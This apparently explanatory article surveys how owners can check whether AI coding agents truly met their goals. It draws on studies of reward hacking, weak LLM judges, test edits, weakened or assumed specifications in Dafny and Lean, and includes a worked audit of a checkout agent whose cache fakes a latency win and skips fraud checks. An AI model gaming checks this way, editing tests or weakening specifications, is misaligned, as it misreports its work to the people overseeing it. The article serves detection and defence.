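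OpenAI's guide to goals gives an example of a stricter self-audit. Codex had to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on using neural networks to limit losses in financial trading. It split the paper into claims and recorded how it had tested each one, the evidence, a status and the remaining uncertainty. It marked one claim "close approximate reproduction" because the original random seeds and trained models weren't available. At the end of a coding job, an owner can ask for the same record for each requirement. This makes requirements without evidence easy to spot, although the agent still chooses what to count as evidence.

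When Zhao and colleagues had models review their own work, apparent hacking fell on one benchmark and rose on another. At each review, the model saw the history of its edits and scores and was asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark instead of making real improvements. If it answered yes, its later prompts included that answer as a warning. Zhao and colleagues triggered the reviews either at random or whenever the visible score improved, and also varied how often they happened.

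| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking on Kernel-Bench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

If self-review worked reliably, reviewing after 20% of steps should help about as much as reviewing after 15%. On Kernel-Bench, reviewing after 20% did no better than never reviewing. The ALE-Bench figures don't suggest that self-review is a dependable fix either, though they come from only ten problems, such as scheduling and packing, and Zhao and colleagues put the uncertainty in one model's rate at 19 points either way. The review gave the model no new facts, since the model saw only the visible scores and never the real ones.

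A self-audit is worth more if the agent has at least run the product. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each build a small task-management service 15 times and logged whether they ever ran their own demo of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every run, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, GPT-5-mini in 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

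This rate tracks a model's ability only loosely, though Canedo treats it as a sign of ability. Haiku ran its demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower for quality, about 6.5 out of 10 to GPT-5's 7.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its demo and scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of these models are also well behind current ones. Whether the agent ran its program is more useful as a check on a single run, and the harness's record of commands shows this. If the agent never started the program, its claim that the program works is a guess.

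### A model that reads the conversation

Claude Code's judge hasn't spent hours on one interpretation of the request, so it may notice that the agent tested only part of it. But the judge depends on what appears in the conversation. Suppose the condition is that the full suite passes, and the agent runs only the shipping tests, then reports "12 passed" and says that all tests pass. A small, fast model acting as the judge might not question whether the other tests were run, though a careful reader would.

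According to Anthropic, when the verdict is "not yet met", the judge's reason becomes guidance for the agent's next turn. This helps an honest agent find what is missing, but it also shows an agent gaming the condition what evidence the judge was looking for.

The closest evidence on how well such a reader spots cheating comes from TRACE, a benchmark presented in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic coding sessions, and 517 remained after three software engineers reviewed the set. The agent cheats in 268 of these and works honestly in the other 249. Sessions average about 26 messages.

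GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, with a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it saw several together. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the cheating sessions and one for the honest sessions. For the cheating sessions, F1 combines the share that the judge caught with the share of its accusations that were right. The 63% is therefore not the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, although Deshpande and colleagues call it a "detection rate" and describe it that way.

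On the full set of 517, a judge that never flagged an honest agent would score 45% if it caught one in eight cheats, and 63% if it caught about a third. GPT-5.2 may have caught more than that while also flagging some honest agents. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The researchers also read a sample of each model's verdicts to see what went wrong. If the user in the session had accepted the work, the judge often reasoned that "the user explicitly accepted this" and saw no problem. Judges were also too trusting when the agent had been open about a shortcut. Similarly, an agent working under a goal might write that it has simplified the price lookup for now, and the judge might give it credit for candour even though the requirement is still unmet.

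Every model did better when it could compare sessions. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it never flagged an honest agent as cheating, but it missed most of the cheats. Its score rose by 34 points when it was given ten sessions at once. An owner usually has just one run to judge. She could give the model a few honest runs from earlier jobs for comparison, though the study didn't test that.

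Judges would probably do better on ordinary cheating than on TRACE, because the instructions for writing TRACE's sessions called for hacks that were hard to spot. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, the judges in TRACE were told to look for cheating, while Claude Code's judge only has to decide whether the condition holds.

### A script that reruns the check

A script can run the tests itself and check the exit code, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. In Claude Code, the owner can set up a Stop hook to run a script after every turn. The script and the settings file that calls it need the same protection as the tests, because the agent may be able to edit them.

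A script also detects only the exact pattern it was written to find. One of Canedo's rules was that the services inside the program mustn't call each other directly, and a script enforced this by looking for service files that imported another service's file. In 11 of the 90 runs, the script found no violations, but a model judge rated compliance with the rules at 5 out of 10 or lower. Some of these programs passed one service to another at start-up, so the second could call the first directly without importing its file.

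The model judge made mistakes too. It gave one program 10 out of 10 for compliance even though the script had found a forbidden import. Canedo also had GPT-5 regrade a third of the programs, and its compliance scores averaged 1.3 points higher than those of the original judge, Sonnet 4.6. If an owner sets a pass mark of 7, her choice of judge can therefore affect whether a program passes.

### A model that inspects the code

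In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared three ways of detecting cheating: a model that reads the finished program, held-out tests, and a check that flags edits to the test files. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could read and change the test cases and the script that ran them. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten. A person then reviewed the flagged programs.

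GPT-5 did well as the model judge. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, it missed none of the confirmed cases and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program with an adjustable setting. On the nine ambiguous problems, it missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though most of these four errors were debatable. The researchers only spot-checked programs that no method had flagged, so these figures would probably not include a cheat that got past every method.

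The alarm on edited test files went off six times, all for Gemini, and all six programs were correct. In five cases the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had changed the script because it thought the script was faulty. The alarm is still worth having because agents in ImpossibleBench often cheated by editing tests, but a person has to review the cases it flags.

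Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Of these, seven cheated, three used heuristics such as returning 0 for every large input, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or mishandled an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs passed all the visible and held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues dropped held-out tests from their later experiments.

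SpecBench's held-out tests did expose gaps of 40 points and more, but those tests combine features, while EvilGenie's came from the same pool as its visible tests. If every large input in that pool has the answer 0, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will pass, however the researchers divide the pool. A contest problem also needs only a short program, with few features to combine.

The studies also measure different things. EvilGenie measures whether the agent cheated, so it counts the four programs that failed without cheating as false alarms. An owner who wants to know whether the job is finished should reject those four programs too, so held-out tests are more useful to her than EvilGenie's results suggest.

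Gabor and colleagues point out that ImpossibleBench's judges did much worse on bug fixes in real projects than on contest problems. They also quote METR's figures for a judge that missed 16.7% of the cheats and flagged 4.6% of the honest runs on more complex tasks. METR found 18 cheats in 789 runs by GPT-5. On those runs, a judge with the same error rates would flag 15 cheats and about 35 honest runs, so roughly seven in ten flags would be wrong. Only three of the roughly 740 unflagged runs would contain a cheat.

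A judge that checks for cheating works well for choosing which runs a person should read. Its verdict alone isn't enough to show that a job is finished, because an agent that didn't cheat may still have produced a program that doesn't work.

### A person

The owner is the only judge who knows what she wanted, but she has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) each engineer merged. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

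The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Nearly all of the fall was in reviews with written comments, which dropped from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around 50%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month before and after, but the number they approved without a comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

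The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that the lighter review did no sudden harm. Perhaps many of the lost comments weren't catching bugs. But the reversal rate excludes bugs that nobody has noticed yet or that somebody fixed without reversing the change. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which paid for AI tools without limits.

Automated reviewers also make work for people. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written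 changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

### An audit that fits in an afternoon

With so little attention to spare, the owner should spend it on things the other judges can't see. For a job that took an agent all night, she could work through these steps:

1. **List the requirements.** Take them from the goal, before reading the agent's closing message. In Microsoft's study, one such message listed features as finished when the library that should have contained them didn't exist.
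2. **Name the evidence for each one.** A passing suite is evidence only for requirements that some test covers. For the rest, she needs another check.
3. **Read the changes to tests first.** Include test settings and benchmark data. If the agent weakened any of these, the results that depend on them mean little.
4. **Rerun everything in a clean copy.** Bring in only the folder the agent was allowed to edit, then add the held-out tests.
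5. **Use the product as a customer would.** Do several things in a row, since tests tend to start afresh each time.
6. **Disable a part and rerun the tests.** If they still pass, either the product doesn't use that part or the tests don't notice it.

Suppose an agent claims to have met the checkout goal, with its 120 ms target and its rules about fraud checks and prices. The numbers here are invented. At the start, the p95 was 180 ms and the p99 was 240 ms. The agent reports that its last three runs had p95s of 112, 114 and 113 ms, that the p99 is now 150 ms, that all 642 tests pass, and that it edited only the permitted folder.

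The owner lists the requirements and looks for evidence that each has been met. The benchmark covers the p95 and p99. For the stock check, the fraud check and current prices, the agent's only evidence is that the test suite passes, so she marks those three as unproven.

The diff contains no changes to existing tests or the benchmark. The agent has added a cache and two tests for it. The cache stores the result of each checkout and reuses it when the same basket comes in again. Caching is a normal way to speed up a program, and a model looking for cheats might well approve it.

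In a clean copy, the suite passes and the benchmark gives p95s of 116, 118 and 117 ms. A script would report success at this point. The owner then runs the benchmark with 1,000 baskets the agent has never seen, and the p95 is 171 ms.

She finds the reason in the benchmark, which sends the same 40 baskets 25 times each. Only the first appearance of each basket needs the full calculation, so just 40 of the 1,000 requests, or 4%, are slow. The p95 doesn't reflect the slowest 5%. Real customers rarely fill identical baskets, so most of them would wait nearly as long as before.

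Next, she buys a mug on the shop's test site for 12, raises its price to 15 and buys it again. The site still charges her 12. No test in the suite changes a price between two orders.

Finally, she disables the fraud check in a spare copy, so it approves every order without contacting the fraud service. All 642 tests still pass, which means the suite provided no evidence about fraud. She restores the check and counts the calls during a normal benchmark run. There are 1,000 stock checks but only 40 fraud checks, because the cache reuses the old fraud verdict along with the old price.

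| Requirement | Agent's evidence | Owner's finding | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p95 below 120 ms | 112, 114 and 113 ms | 171 ms with new baskets | No |
| p99 no higher than 240 ms | 150 ms | 236 ms with new baskets | Yes |
| Correctness suite passes | 642 passed | 642 passed in a clean copy | Yes |
| Stock check on every order | Suite passes | 1,000 calls for 1,000 orders | Yes |
| Fraud check on every order | Suite passes | 40 calls for 1,000 orders | No |
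| Current prices | Suite passes | Old price after a change | No |
| Edits only in the permitted folder | Git's list of files | The diff agrees | Yes |

An agent auditing itself could have marked this goal complete in good faith, and a model reading the conversation would have found no evidence against it. The owner doesn't need to determine whether the agent knew that the benchmark repeated its baskets. She sends the job back with a test that changes a price between orders, another that counts the fraud checks, and a benchmark with 1,000 different baskets. For the next audit, she generates a new set of baskets and doesn't show it to the agent.

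## When proof means a machine-checked proof

In the checkout audit, the owner found the missing fraud checks only because she thought to count them. Some requirements can be checked for every possible order, not just the ones somebody tried. In formal verification, the owner states the requirement in logic, the agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program checks the proof. An agent can't pass this check by storing the answers to known inputs, but it can still exploit a requirement that is too weak.

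### A specification, a program and a proof

Here is the shop's shipping rule in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, with amounts in pence:

```dafny
method ShippingCost(total: int) returns (cost: int)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 5000 ==> cost == 0
  ensures total < 5000 ==> cost == 500
{
  if total >= 5000 { cost := 0; } else { cost := 500; }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which state what must be true of the result (`==>` means "implies"). Together, these lines are the specification, and the code in braces is the program. Three tests left 2^99,997 possible rules for which orders ship free, but these two postconditions leave only one. Program D, which gives free shipping only to orders of exactly 50 or 80, would fail because it breaks the first postcondition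 for an order of 51.

Dafny turns the specification and the program into logical claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver can handle a simple program without help, but a loop can run any number of times, so it usually needs a hint called a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for a number in a list and returns its first position. The invariant is that none of the items examined so far is the number. Dafny checks that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postconditions when the loop ends. These checks cover lists of every length without running the program.

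Verus does much the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the author builds a proof in steps and a small program called the kernel checks the result. It doesn't matter how the agent found the proof, because acceptance depends on the kernel. Users of Dafny and Verus also have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program.

### Sorting a list

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order:

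```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires each item in the output to be no larger than any item after it. This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so the program meets its specification and Dafny accepts it.

The user can close this hole by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input:

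```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many copies of each item it contains. If the user had compared ordinary sets, the program could turn 7, 7, 3 into 3, 7 and still pass. Together, the two postconditions allow exactly one output for each input, so a program that returns a wrong list can't pass.

A sorting program that provably meets both postconditions can still be too slow to use. It could try arrangements of the list one by one until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 77 years. Dafny requires a proof that the program eventually finishes, but neither postcondition limits its running time or memory use.

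Agents do sometimes sacrifice speed in this way. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write verified versions of 43 software projects in Lean. They found five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements met all 250 conditions in their specifications. When the same agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. Ye and colleagues don't consider this cheating. That seems right, since the specifications didn't require speed, but it means that an owner who cares about speed has to measure it separately.

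### When a proof only looks finished

An agent can also pass a verifier without proving what the user asked for. If it can edit the specification, it can weaken a postcondition until any program meets it, or add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. For example, if `ShippingCost` required a total of at least 5,000 pence, a program that shipped everything free would pass. The agent can also leave the specification unchanged and assume part of what it was supposed to prove. Verification languages let programmers postpone a proof by marking a claim as assumed, and the verifier treats that claim as true in the meantime.

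The first precaution is to lock the specification. The grader in *Vero* copies only the parts that the agent was allowed to write into a fresh copy of the project. The second is to list the assumptions. Lean can print every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a theorem depends on, and the grader rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved list.

The third is to run an independent checker. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) count a proof only if a separate program accepts it, whatever the agent reported. Even a kernel can have bugs, so it helps to have several. Lean's website lists Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of independent proof checkers.

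In *Vero*, the grader rejected 368 results because of their listed assumptions, though not all of them were attempts to deceive. The most common cause was a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of using the kernel. In Ye and colleagues' example, the claim was true and the command was legitimate Lean, but anyone relying on the result would have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

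One submission during the benchmark's development would have got past both the lock and the list. Its proof covered only one version of a function, but the computer ran another. The version that ran gave the right answers on 20,440 generated examples, so testing wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses the language feature that made this possible.

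Ma, Zhang and colleagues built similar precautions into training. A complete proof of the original specification scores 2 to 3 points, and an honest partial proof scores 0 to 1. A program that verifies only because the agent altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. Submitting nothing scores −1.5. A stuck agent therefore scores best by submitting the partial proof it has, whereas a reward for passing tests gives every honest failure zero.

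On held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, the largest model trained this way wrote a verified program 93.5% of the time. The same model trained with a pass-or-fail reward did so 71.0% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 62 programs, in which case the difference would be 14 programs.

### What agents can prove

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for measuring how well models do vericoding, the paper's term for writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. On most tasks, nine models got five attempts each and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

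| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 68% |
| Verus | 44% | GPT-5, 31% |
| Lean | 27% | GPT-5, 18% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because its programs use ordinary computer integers, which overflow when they get too large, while Dafny's integers have no limit. They think models did poorly in Lean because most of the Lean in the models' training data was mathematics. The tasks were small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code.

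A year later, some benchmarks of small tasks had little room left for improvement. Ganguly and colleagues' system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. It resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark on which Bursuc and colleagues' nine models together had solved 25%. The comparison is loose, because those models had to write the program as well as the proof. EasyProver's tasks also count as resolved if it proves a statement false, which is useful to an owner but different from proving the statement true.

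EasyProver did much worse on code that was closer to ordinary software. Ganguly and colleagues had one agent write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them automatically into Lean, and had another agent write statements about them. EasyProver had to show, for instance, that numbers never overflowed and that the program never read past the end of a list. Given 30 minutes per statement, it proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an agent wrote them and nothing has confirmed them.

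*Vero* tests whole projects, with a 90-minute limit for each. The costs below cover all 43 projects, including the failures:

| Agent | Projects fully verified, of 43 | Total cost | Cost per verified project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | $2,865 | $106 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $1,983 | $248 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $928 | $464 |
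| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $633 | $317 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual conditions but proved every condition in only 63% of the projects. Ye and colleagues count only fully proved projects because the program may violate any condition left unproved. The time limit probably hurt the Claude models, which were still adding proofs when it expired.

One project was a piggy bank for digital money. Every agent proved the same 17 of the project's 23 conditions and failed on the other six. The 17 concerned single actions, such as rejecting a negative deposit or allowing only the owner to break the bank open. The other six concerned sequences of actions. One, for example, required the recorded balance to match the money held after any series of transactions. The shop's stale-price bug also involves a sequence, because it appears only when somebody changes a price between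 two orders.

### How often the specification is the problem

Bursuc and colleagues read up to five successful programs for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So roughly a quarter of these successes proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended. The sample can't have been much larger than 120 programs, and it included only successes, which probably raises the rate because a weak specification is easier to satisfy.

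The paper describes the models in these cases as "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak". The benchmark's checks for altered specifications and unproved assumptions don't catch these solutions, because the agent has met the specification exactly as written.

A specification can also describe the wrong thing precisely. The specification for `ShippingCost` doesn't say whether `total` is the price before or after a discount. If the checkout page passes in the price before the discount, the shop still has its earlier discount bug, even though the proof is correct.

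In SWE-Proof, the other benchmark that Ma, Zhang and colleagues used, the proof is less closely tied to the code the agent delivers. Each task pairs a repair to a popular Python project with a small, separate Python program that models the repair's intended behaviour. After training, the agent could write a verified version of the small program for every held-out task. When it also had to deliver the repair, only 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's withheld tests. The proof covers only the small program, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the repair. Some good repairs may also have failed, because the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found many faulty tests.

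An owner can test a specification much as she would test a test suite. She can ask a second agent for the most useless program that meets the specification. In the sorting example, the agent would soon produce one that returns the empty list. She can also write a few deliberately wrong programs and check that the verifier rejects them. Researchers are working on more systematic methods, such as *DafnyCert* (2026), which certifies the strength of Dafny specifications.

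Some specifications have the opposite fault and are impossible to meet. *Vero* lets an agent prove that no program could meet a condition, or that several conditions contradict one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They also give a stuck agent an honest way to stop, and an owner can trust a proof more than a written excuse because a machine has checked it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

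In mathematics too, checking an argument is separate from checking what it is about. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow.

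If the Lean proof of a result passes the checks described above, a mathematician doesn't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid. She still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. For example, one manuscript reportedly claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Given a Lean proof of this claim, she would check that the formal statement used the right function and the right region. She would also have to judge whether the result was new and whether it mattered, which Lean can't determine. She would still have to read the manuscript to learn from it, because the kernel checks only the Lean code.

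Somebody has to check every step of a manuscript that has no Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results could contain errors. When the papers were released, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians hadn't confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that the advisory group OpenAI had consulted hadn't endorsed the findings.

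OpenAI's smaller release in August was easier to check. It had ten results in 249 pages, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no unproved placeholders. A reader could therefore check whether the results were valid by reading the formal statements and their definitions instead of following the full arguments.

### What to prove, and what it costs

Proof suits goals where the specification is short and stable and the program is more complicated, especially if mistakes would have serious consequences. Code that compresses a file is a good example, because decompressing the result must return the original file. The projects in *Vero* include encoders, cryptography, financial contracts and tools for working with dates.

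Most of the shop's other goals are less suited to proof. The 120 ms target depends on the server, the network and the payment company, so the owner has to measure it. No formula can express whether customers find the checkout page easy to use. But she could specify that the program never takes payment for an order without checking that order for fraud, and that it charges the current price. The agent's cache would have violated both requirements. The proof would still have to assume that the fraud service and the price database work correctly.

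The most expensive agent in *Vero* cost only about $67 per project, but people also have to prepare the specifications. Curators spent between several hours and a few days on each project, much of it reviewing definitions and specifications. Longer specifications take more time to read, and the typical one has 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which comes from real projects, compared with 16 in DafnyBench.

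Proofs need maintenance, even though nobody has to read them. The best agent in *Vero* typically wrote about 65 lines of program and over 1,000 lines of proof. A change to one function can break proofs throughout a project, and *Vero* didn't test how well agents repair them afterwards.

Proof tools may not support existing code at all. Ganguly and colleagues successfully translated 87% of the 2,356 puzzles they attempted from Rust to Lean, but they had already excluded programs that need hash tables, which are common in ordinary software. They checked that each translation matched the original by running both on the same test inputs, so whether a proof about the Lean version applies to the Rust program that people run still depends partly on tests.

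The shop's owner therefore has little reason to verify the whole website. She could ask for proofs about the small part of the program that sets prices and takes payments, and keep measuring its speed with baskets the agent hasn't seen.
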